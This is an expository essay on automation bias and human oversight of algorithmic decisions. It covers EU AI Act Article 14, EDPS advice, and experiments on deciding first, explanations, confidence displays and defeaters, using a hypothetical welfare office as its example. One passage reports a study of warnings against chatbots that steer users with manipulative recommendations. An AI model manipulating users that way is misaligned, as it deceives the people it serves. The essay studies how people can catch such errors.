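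The evidence suggests that human reviewers are unreliable at correcting an algorithm's errors, rather than unable to correct them. Green himself cites a study in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. The veteran radiologists in the mammography experiment also resisted many of the wrong suggestions. Human review that works only some of the time can still be worth having, but it is a poor reason to approve software that would otherwise be too risky to use.

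His second objection is that human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors to the people who use them. After a faulty facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could surely have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen the software.

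In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), human oversight reassured Wisconsin's Supreme Court but did not resolve its doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult the tool as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to show judges a score that must never change a sentence, and the reassurance is false if the score does change sentences.

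People can check an AI's advice when it points them to evidence, as a mark on a mammogram does. But a judge given a risk score has no comparable evidence to examine and can only decide how far to trust the score.

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that using one is appropriate at all. Some uses would be off limits, such as police facial recognition. For others, it would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to provide evidence that they can. He suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use.

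In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. His model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Under this proposal, the welfare office would have to find out whether people like Marta and Jonas catch misread payslips before relying on them. None of the laws above clearly requires that. But the proposal would be expensive for a small town. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may also be more alert than a reviewer at the end of a long shift. The proposal also depends on public bodies that answer to voters, so a private hospital or bank would need a different kind of approval.

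### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias and is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion, and the legislative history does not explain why.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by notifying people that automation bias exists, because the article also requires oversight to be effective. In their view, the provider must at least assess whether its measures have made people aware of the bias. A notice alone would be easy to give but probably not very useful. In Skitka's flight simulation, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference to participants' errors, and a general warning gives the operator even less to act on.

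If the tenant whom Jonas wrongly refused went to court, her lawyer would struggle to prove that automation bias caused the refusal, because people also misread payslips without software. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions made under controlled conditions, so one file is rarely enough. A court could order an experiment that recreates Jonas's working conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive. There is also no established test for automation bias. The nearest comparison is the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, and psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

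They therefore think expert testimony is the only practical option for now. A psychologist could examine the information the provider gave reviewers, the review conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps wouldn't expose Jonas, though they might expose a reviewer who approves a file every two seconds.

It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring, in which a provider treats its software as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. With so few candidates, though, the employer might reasonably conclude that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's threshold.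 If a recruiter accepts the software's list, an outsider cannot call that automation bias without deciding whether the list was wrong.

This objection is weaker in the housing case, where checking the payslips against the threshold gives the right answer. This suggests that regulators should start with such decisions, where they can at least tell a good override from a bad one.

The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which is the wrong party because the deployer controls more of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes that include fatigue, workload, training, accountability, the social environment and the design of the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 can be read together with Article 14, so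 that "necessary competence, training and authority" includes awareness of the bias as far as the deployer can influence it. This reading is plausible, but the text does not settle the matter.

Even a broad reading would not cover everything, because some remedies do not involve awareness. If the office gave Jonas half as many files, he might check more payslips without learning anything about automation bias. He may also know all about the bias but have no time to act on it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, and that making the reviewer aware of it is only one possible means.

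The Act also leaves a gap for systems it does not classify as high-risk. One exception to the high-risk category covers software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, so a provider may avoid Article 14, including its clause on automation bias, by relying on a human review that automation bias has weakened. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check their safeguards against the bias before they claim the exception.

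Under a stricter duty, a provider that fears liability for over-reliance might design its software to make reviewers doubt every recommendation. The resulting wrong overrides would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. A duty aimed at appropriate reliance would give the provider a reason to avoid both over-reliance and excessive doubt.

### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

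The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) offers the most detailed advice on what an organisation should do beyond putting a person in the process. It lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from an earlier academic paper. The operator needs the means to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the fourth condition matters. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, they in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones, but performance targets rewarded volume, so many notices went out without a proper review. Telling employees about automation bias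 would have left that incentive in place.

Many of the recommendations concern working conditions. Organisations should give operators stable employment, enough time for each review and protection from reprisals when they override the system. Training should include examples of the system's failures and explain which kind of error is worse in that job. When the work is not urgent, an organisation can ask operators for their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, which also helps it see how much the recommendation changes their answers.

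Other recommendations add checks on the operator. A second person can review the first person's decision, or both can assess the case without knowing each other's answers. "Awareness checkpoints" are short tasks that test whether operators are still paying attention. In one version, used in X-ray screening, software inserts images of fictional threats among the real images and immediately shows the screener whether she found them. This is closely related to a seeded error, but it tests whether she notices a threat rather than whether she rejects wrong advice.

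The EDPS also wants regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like Marta's agreement rate, this figure alone does not show whether the officers used their own judgement.

Perhaps the most demanding recommendation is a "presumption of automation by default". Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. The welfare office could then no longer defend its software by pointing out that Jonas has the final say.

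None of this creates a legal duty, because the EDPS states that its paper does not offer a legal interpretation. The paper also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. Without them, the office could adopt most of the recommendations and still not know whether Jonas checks the payslips.

### Can vague standards be useful?

Defenders of these laws could argue that the vague wording is deliberate. Radiologists, benefits reviewers and artillery officers need different kinds of protection, and a detailed rule that suits one may harm another. Article 14 therefore requires measures that are "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Green accepts that context-dependent standards can be appropriate, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a fixed list of measures for every system would miss important circumstances.

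The SCHUFA ruling is good evidence for this reply. If the GDPR had defined human involvement as one click by a qualified employee, the Court would have had little room to ask what had determined the outcome. Because "solely" was open to interpretation, the Court could address a practice that a literal reading would have permitted. The ruling also makes the loophole Green described in 2022 harder to rely on.

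But the argument applies to the means of protection more than to the result. An emissions limit caps how much an engine may pollute and leaves its design to the carmaker. Similarly, a law could let the welfare office choose its own interface, staffing and training, but require it to show how often its reviewers correct wrong recommendations. The acceptable rate could still differ between a housing office and a hospital. Current law leaves both the means and the measurement open, which makes it tempting to document whatever is easiest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

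The obvious place for such a test is in harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that help companies show they comply with EU law. Laux and Ruschemeier noted in 2025 that the standards for the AI Act were still being prepared, and proposed that these refer to current research on automation bias and other biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on what works.

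They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators and standards bodies would require anything so expensive. The cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This would be better than a warning on the screen, but an office could complete it without ever showing Jonas a wrong recommendation to see what he does.

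The short summary that the European Commission publishes alongside the text of Article 14 repeats that overseers need "awareness of potential over-reliance on AI outputs". The summary is not legally binding and does not explain how a provider could demonstrate that awareness. The 2026 amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems, which gave the standards bodies another 16 months to work this out.

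## Does it help to decide before seeing the recommendation?

Jonas could adopt the software's answer because it was on his screen before he had read the payslips. If the software hid its answer until he had entered his own, he would have to read the payslips, or at least guess. Several experiments have found that wrong recommendations mislead people less often when they are shown late or not at all. But people may also make less use of good advice, so the overall benefit is harder to show.

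### How the procedure works

The software first shows Jonas the payslips, the lease and the income threshold. He enters "approve" or "refuse", and the software locks his answer before showing its own recommendation. If the two differ, Jonas chooses between them and writes down his reason.

Deciding before seeing the recommendation prevents it from becoming an anchor. Locking Jonas's first answer stops him from later changing it to match the software's, so the office can see how often he changes his mind and in which direction. He can also use disagreements to identify which files deserve a second look, which is useful when he has hundreds.

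The benefit of the written reason is less clear. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbots on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two. The participants were not reviewing case files, but the result gives reason to doubt that having to type a sentence will make Jonas think harder.

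In looser versions of the procedure, the software shows its recommendation only when Jonas asks for it, or makes him wait before it appears. Neither version requires him to form a view first, since he could ask for the recommendation on every file or think about something else while he waits. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, participants saw the AI's answer only if they opened the chat, and those who opened it still followed most of its wrong answers. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 files also adds up to more than eight hours.

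In the most radical version, the software never gives a recommendation. It presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the conclusion to the reviewer.

### The meal experiment

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants, recruited online, had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each pictured meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

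A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one instead. Participants could catch this error by looking at the picture.

In one condition, participants had no AI. In others, they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was uncertain. In the three cognitive forcing conditions, they either answered first and could then update their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. Each participant worked under two of these conditions.

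| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best replacement as well, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best replacement as well, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately cut the share of people who found the right ingredient from 49% without AI to 8%. Cognitive forcing raised that share to 27%, recovering less than half of the loss.

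Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but it did not improve overall accuracy. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the recommendation immediately, and about 67% of the time with forcing. This difference is small and could be due to chance. But right recommendations are usually far more common than wrong ones, so even a small loss of accuracy on them can cancel a large gain on the wrong ones.

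The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not good evidence that committing to an answer protects people better than waiting 30 seconds. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, since each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per condition.

### Who benefits, and who dislikes it?

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, but the average ratings show this only weakly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64). The differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant.

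The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. This correlation could mean that unpleasant designs protect people, or that sceptical people reject more suggestions under any design.

A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says doctors and judges may be more willing to accept this kind of friction, whereas people tend to abandon demanding systems in consumer applications and routine decisions. Reviewing housing applications is both professional and routine, so it is hard to say how Marta and Jonas would react.

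Users' ratings are also a poor guide to which safeguards work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft that came with it. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and others did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load, but users found the what-if questions more helpful. Combining the two seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm.

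The benefit of forcing may also depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score for this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the increase among high scorers was statistically significant.

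This would be a problem for employers, because the measure would least help the reviewers who need it most. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally. Accuracy rose from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the others. Perhaps forcing made both groups look at the picture, but the less motivated group did not go on to work out the best replacement.

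People with a high need for cognition gained most from the forcing designs, but they trusted them less than the simple designs and were less keen to use them. The other participants rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter measures might therefore suit people who are less inclined to think hard, who seem not to mind them. They also suggest using the most effective measures only in the few cases where these are likely to change the outcome. That would reduce the annoyance, but the software would have to predict which of its own recommendations need checking.

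### Radiologists who decide first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when professionals see an AI's assessment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and judged whether each of 33 findings was present. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment and could then revise their answers.

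The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed a diagnosis after learning that the AI's was different. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They found the AI less useful, though the extra step did not slow them down.

Radiologists who saw this AI's recommendations immediately did only marginally better than those who decided first, although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also adopted its errors. Deciding first kept the other group from adopting some of those errors, but also from following about as much good advice. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made little difference to how much the AI influenced them, perhaps because radiologists look for those carefully anyway.

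Screening programmes have long used a stronger form of separation, independent double reading, in which neither radiologist starts from the other's answer. If both see the same AI output first, they are no longer fully independent, even if they never speak to each other. In the small pilot study of July 2026, readers detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. At those rates, two readers with otherwise unrelated errors would both miss about 8% of these cancers without the AI and about 37% with it.

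In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even veteran radiologists followed many wrong AI suggestions. None of them rated the image before seeing the suggestion, so the experiment did not test whether doing so would help.

The German screening programme shows the "normal" tag before the reading and the alert after it. Its radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts and were far more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists. One likely reason is that an alert gives the radiologist a specific region to look at again. Accepting it also sends the case to a conference of readers, so she doesn't have to declare her first reading wrong. The "normal" tag has no such protection, and a wrong one could discourage a careful search.

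Forensic science has a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear prints first studies the smudged one alone and records its features. She then looks at the suspect's prints, and must document any later change to her notes. If she saw the clear prints first, they might lead her to see matching details in the smudge.

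Using the procedure doesn't imply that the examiner is careless or dishonest. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) rejects the idea that only unethical or incompetent experts are biased, and notes that a competent-looking report can hide a biased judgement. For the same reason, Marta would have to decide first even though she normally checks the payslips. But the examiner needs the suspect's prints for her comparison, whereas a recommendation is already a conclusion, which Marta could adopt without comparing anything.

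### What happens after the recommendation appears?

Deciding first protects Jonas from the software's influence only until he sees its answer. After that, he can still abandon his own answer when it is correct or defend it when it is wrong.

Suppose the software gets 950 of 1,000 applications right, Jonas's own first answer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 files. The software is wrong in 45 of these and Jonas in the other 95. Both are wrong on five more files, where he has no disagreement to alert him to the mistake. His final accuracy depends on how he resolves the 140 disagreements.

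| When the answers differ, Jonas... | Software errors he corrects | His own errors he keeps | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always adopts the software's answer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| always keeps his own answer | 45 | 95 | 100 |
| checks again and is right 80% of the time | 36 | 19 | 33 |

Deciding first achieves nothing if the decision-maker always gives in to the software's recommendation, and if he never gives in, the office makes twice as many wrong decisions as the software would alone. The benefit comes from looking at the evidence again, and the first judgement helps mainly by showing him where to look.

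The veterinary radiologists behaved more like the reviewer who always keeps his own answer. According to earlier research cited by Fogliato and colleagues, people find it hard to reverse a decision because they have already invested effort in it and tend to favour information that confirms it. They also regret a reversal more, even when it improves the outcome. Asking Jonas to justify his final decision could make this worse if he treats the request as a demand to defend his first answer.

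Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, attribute the difficulty to how the procedure divides the work. The person and the machine analyse the case separately, and the person must then infer from the machine's output how it was reached. By then, she is anchored to her own prediction. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the radiologists' reluctance to revise.

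Jonas could also give a token first answer. If most applicants qualify, he can enter "approve" on every file without reading it, wait for the recommendation and switch whenever it is "refuse". The log would show a first judgement, a revision and a reason, even though he had not assessed any of the applications himself.

The form itself can encourage this. In the veterinary experiment, every finding was set to "no" and 0% likelihood until the radiologist changed it. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who skipped a finding still recorded a first judgement, and it was very likely to be right. There is no sign that the radiologists skipped findings deliberately. Still, an office that wants real first judgements should start with a blank answer, even though this adds a click for reviewers.

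### Evidence without a recommendation

If people either defer to a recommendation or stubbornly resist it, one option is to stop giving recommendations. Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it "evaluative AI". The operator considers a possible answer, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. She can then examine the alternatives in the same way.

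Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the answer is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

A positive weight supports the answer, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the evidence makes no difference. Suppose Marta wonders whether a tenant will fall behind on the rent, and the file shows a missed payment last year. If 30% of tenants who fall behind had missed a payment the year before, compared with 10% of those who don't, the weight is log(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. The tenant also has a permanent job. Permanent jobs are half as common among tenants who fall behind as among those who don't, so the weight is log(0.5), or about −0.7.

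If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up to about 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. A tenant who started with a 40% chance of falling behind now has a 50% chance. Marta can see which evidence raised the estimate and which lowered it, and discount any evidence she knows is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a photo of a patient's skin, which the model might treat as strong evidence but a clinician should ignore. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind, which shows positive and negative evidence for different skin-cancer diagnoses.

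In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked ordinary people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction.

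The evaluative group made better decisions than the other two groups. Its members relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation, though they also made slightly less use of right ones. This is a better result than the veterinary radiologists', whose gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But the participants were not professionals, and their answers did not affect anyone's home.

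All three prices were equally likely at the start, so the AI predicted whichever had the highest total weight of evidence. Participants could also add up the weights themselves and work out the hidden recommendation. Jonas might do this, perhaps by counting plus signs.

Participants in the evaluative group also paid more attention to the displayed evidence than to their own background knowledge. This helps if the evidence is sound, but not if the welfare software has misread a payslip and presents the wrong income as evidence against the applicant.

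Holding back information does not always help, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people saw part of an AI's solution, all of it, or no explanation. People relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions at scale, which could well include those made by an office that handles thousands of simple applications.

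### Which tasks suit a first judgement?

The case for deciding first is strongest when the operator can see the evidence and reach a short answer without help, as when finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrates or checking a payslip against a threshold. For these tasks, there is fairly good evidence that requiring people to decide first makes them follow wrong advice less often, but much less evidence that it improves their decisions overall. Fogliato and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with non-experts in which making a prediction first produced marginal gains or no detectable difference.

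Predicting whether someone will become violent is a different task, because nothing in the file settles the answer. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that nobody had explored how delaying advice or deciding first would affect psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues have since tested three forcing measures in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence risk. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the measures reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

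People may have had so little confidence in their own judgement of the risk that making one first gave them no reason to resist the AI. If so, forcing will help least in the many uses of AI that produce risk scores, including some in courts and child welfare. A single experiment is not enough to establish this, and the measures may have failed for other reasons.

Withholding the recommendation has worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a description of the situation, without recommending a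 response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

The clinicians and non-experts still had to work out what the flag meant for their decision, which may be why it influenced them less. An employer could try flags without adding a step to the task or slowing anyone down. But a flag can be as biased as a recommendation, and reviewers may learn to treat it as one.

Forming a full judgement first is often impractical when the AI produces a long text. An operator who had to write her own report before reading the AI's draft would lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save. She could instead note the main points she expects to find, or answer questions about the assumptions behind the draft, as participants did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

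## What can the interface do once the recommendation is shown?

Many employers won't accept an extra step before every recommendation. Even if the housing office displays "refuse" as soon as Jonas opens the file, the interface's designers can still change what appears around that word and what he has to do before he can click.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

The interface can show an explanation so that people can reject the recommendation if the explanation is bad, but this has often failed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations seemed to make people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone.

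One possible reason is that an explanation makes software look competent even if nobody examines the explanation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite an experiment in which 84 college students rated the same reasoning as more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a human adviser.

Some studies report that people make better decisions when the AI explains its recommendations, but these results can be misleading. If the AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing.

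Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that the explanations in earlier experiments saved too little effort. In the meal experiment, for example, checking the AI's nutritional figures took about as much work as judging the meal unaided, so it was tempting to accept the AI's answer.

In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people who saw one followed fewer wrong answers. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand.

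In the fourth experiment, people also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. This suggests that payment contributed to the result of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, which always combined it with feedback. The fifth experiment measured the monetary value people placed on explanations, which was higher when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

So for the housing office, a useful explanation makes the payslip quicker to check. If the software highlights the line it used, and this cuts Marta's check from 40 seconds to 10, she finds an error about every three minutes instead of every 13. The sentence "income above the limit" saves her no time, because she still has to look for the income.

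An easy check can miss what the software missed. Marta will check the highlighted line, but if the software overlooked a second payslip, nothing on the screen leads her to it. Some recommendations are also harder to check than others. A route through a maze is easy to check, but even a clear explanation may do little to help a judge check a risk score.

### Confidence, sources and partial answers

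Software can also display a confidence level for each recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review which concluded that automation bias tends to be stronger when people lack this information. Displaying it doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In the meal experiment, people rarely caught the AI's errors when they used the immediate designs, one of which included a note about uncertainty.

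A confidence display helps only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it labels 100 of 1,000 recommendations "low confidence", and 35 of its 50 errors are among them. More than a third of the labelled recommendations are wrong, so the user has good reason to examine them closely. But one in 60 of the other 900 is also wrong, and the display may make those 15 errors harder to catch because recommendations without the label look safe.

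Links to sources could more directly reduce the effort of checking. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for scientists, participants could follow the assistant's references and check whether the cited material supported the recommendation. The citations helped to build trust, but that doesn't show participants caught more errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link is probably worth having if it opens the payslip at the right line, but one that opens a 30-page case file may do little except make the recommendation look well supported.

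Designers can also change the form of the explanation. A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning for the user to reconstruct, and a contrastive one gives the reasons the AI chose its answer over a plausible alternative. Ghosh and colleagues report that such approaches reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, in some cases without making people less accurate. But in the 2025 study of partial answers, people resisted wrong answers best when they saw the whole solution. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account could explain this, since a complete solution may be easier to check than a fragment.

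The interface can also turn the software's assessment into a question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which questions helped people tell good claims from bad ones better than explanations did. Jonas would see "Does this payslip show more than €1,900?" instead of "income above the limit". He could still click "yes" without looking, but he would at least know what to look for.

### Should it take more effort to disagree?

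Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone departs from the recommendation. Jonas can agree with one click, but if he disagrees he might spend two minutes writing a justification, which is the time he needs for three files. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such rules make the software's answer the standard and require people to defend any other answer. Over time, staff may challenge the software less, even when they have good reasons to. The researchers don't test this in an experiment, but it is plausible in an office with a backlog.

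The office could instead require the same effort for both answers. Typing a reason for every decision, at 15 seconds each, would add four hours per 1,000 files, perhaps for as little benefit as in the test of chatbot warnings. Requiring no reason for either answer would save time, but the office would lose the record that an applicant needs for an appeal. A compromise is to have reviewers select the document that decided the case, whichever answer they give.

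Equal effort isn't always the right aim, either. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, the office could require a reason for every refusal, whatever the software recommends. Jonas would then do the extra work because a tenant may lose money.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Making recommendations easier to check helps if Jonas is trying to save effort, but much less if he has read the payslip and trusts the software anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first failure weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In their example of strong automation bias, a radiologist's software labels a lung nodule "benign". He sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked for years, and he knows that both are warning signs, but he still discharges the patient because he considers the software a better judge than himself.

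Two tools have been proposed to help operators judge a recommendation once it is shown. A reflection machine questions the operator about the recommendation, for example by asking why the software gave this answer, what it may have overlooked, or whether the evidence allows another answer. A defeater is information that undermines the recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or processing behind the recommendation, while a rebutting defeater supports a different answer.

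Here is how both might look in the housing office. The income limit is €1,900 a month. The tenant's payslip shows net pay of €1,780, but the software has read it as €1,980.

| Part of the screen | What Jonas sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse. Net pay of €1,980 is above the limit of €1,900. |
| Undercutting defeater | The payslip is a poor scan, and the second digit of the amount is unclear. |
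| Rebutting defeater | The bank statement shows a salary payment of €1,780 for the same month. |
| Reflection question | Which document shows the tenant's income, and what amount do you read there? |

The undercutting defeater gives Jonas a reason not to rely on the €1,980 figure, but he could still guess that it is right. The rebutting defeater gives him a reason to approve. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this kind better suited to countering automation bias, and it seems more likely to change the mind of someone who trusts the software too much. The reflection question doesn't reveal whether anything is wrong, so it can appear even when the software has found no reason for doubt.

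If the software can find the bank statement, sometimes it should simply correct its recommendation. Defeaters are most useful where the evidence really conflicts and someone has to weigh it. For example, the bank payment might include a refund of travel expenses, which the software has no record of but Jonas can find out about.

The reflection machine could also be biased or miss the important point. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions instead of stating facts, so it gives people less to defer to. They add that developers can now keep language models within narrower limits. The first reply is convincing for an open question such as "What amount do you read there?" It is weaker when the machine selects which inconsistencies to point out, because Jonas may assume it has found them all. He may also treat a screen without defeaters as proof that the recommendation is sound.

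Jovchevski and colleagues concede several other limits. Both tools take time, too many defeaters could overload the operator or lead him to ignore them, and a compulsory conversation with a reflection machine could become a formality. To keep the conversation from becoming a formality, they propose varying the follow-up questions and basing them on what the operator has said. But over months of use, the operator and a language model may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge him. Jovchevski and colleagues did not test either tool, and the right number of questions or defeaters is likely to differ between jobs.

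### An experiment with questions about an AI's plan

A January 2026 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues comes close to testing a reflection machine. AI systems increasingly write a plan before they carry out a longer task, and the user is supposed to review it. The 214 participants each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), which the drafts repeated.

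Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered their group's questions, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

The 45 people in the assumptions group had to question at least one step of the plan. The 50 in the what-if group chose the step they considered most important and imagined it failing or changing. Another 59 people answered both sets of questions, and the 60 in the control group just clicked "Proceed".

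The results are less clear than the abstract's claim that the questions about assumptions worked best against over-reliance. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans and the what-if group the most, a statistically significant difference. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison does not show that either set of questions worked better than a "Proceed" button.

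A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at less than half those in the control group. This analysis exactly reverses the order of the groups in the unadjusted results, and the tasks with errors go from harder to easier. A plausible explanation is that someone coded the outcome the wrong way round, in which case the adjusted result would favour the questions about assumptions. If the coding is correct, those questions did harm. Until someone clears this up, the experiment only weakly supports either conclusion.

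Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. Participants rated the questions about assumptions as less demanding than the combined set, but found the combined set more helpful than either single set. The two single sets did not differ significantly in helpfulness.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks while thinking aloud. The questions often sent them back to steps of the plan they had skipped and to source material they had barely read. This is encouraging, though looking at the evidence again doesn't guarantee that people will find the error. Six preferred the questions about assumptions, four the what-if questions and one no questions.

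### Approving what an AI agent does

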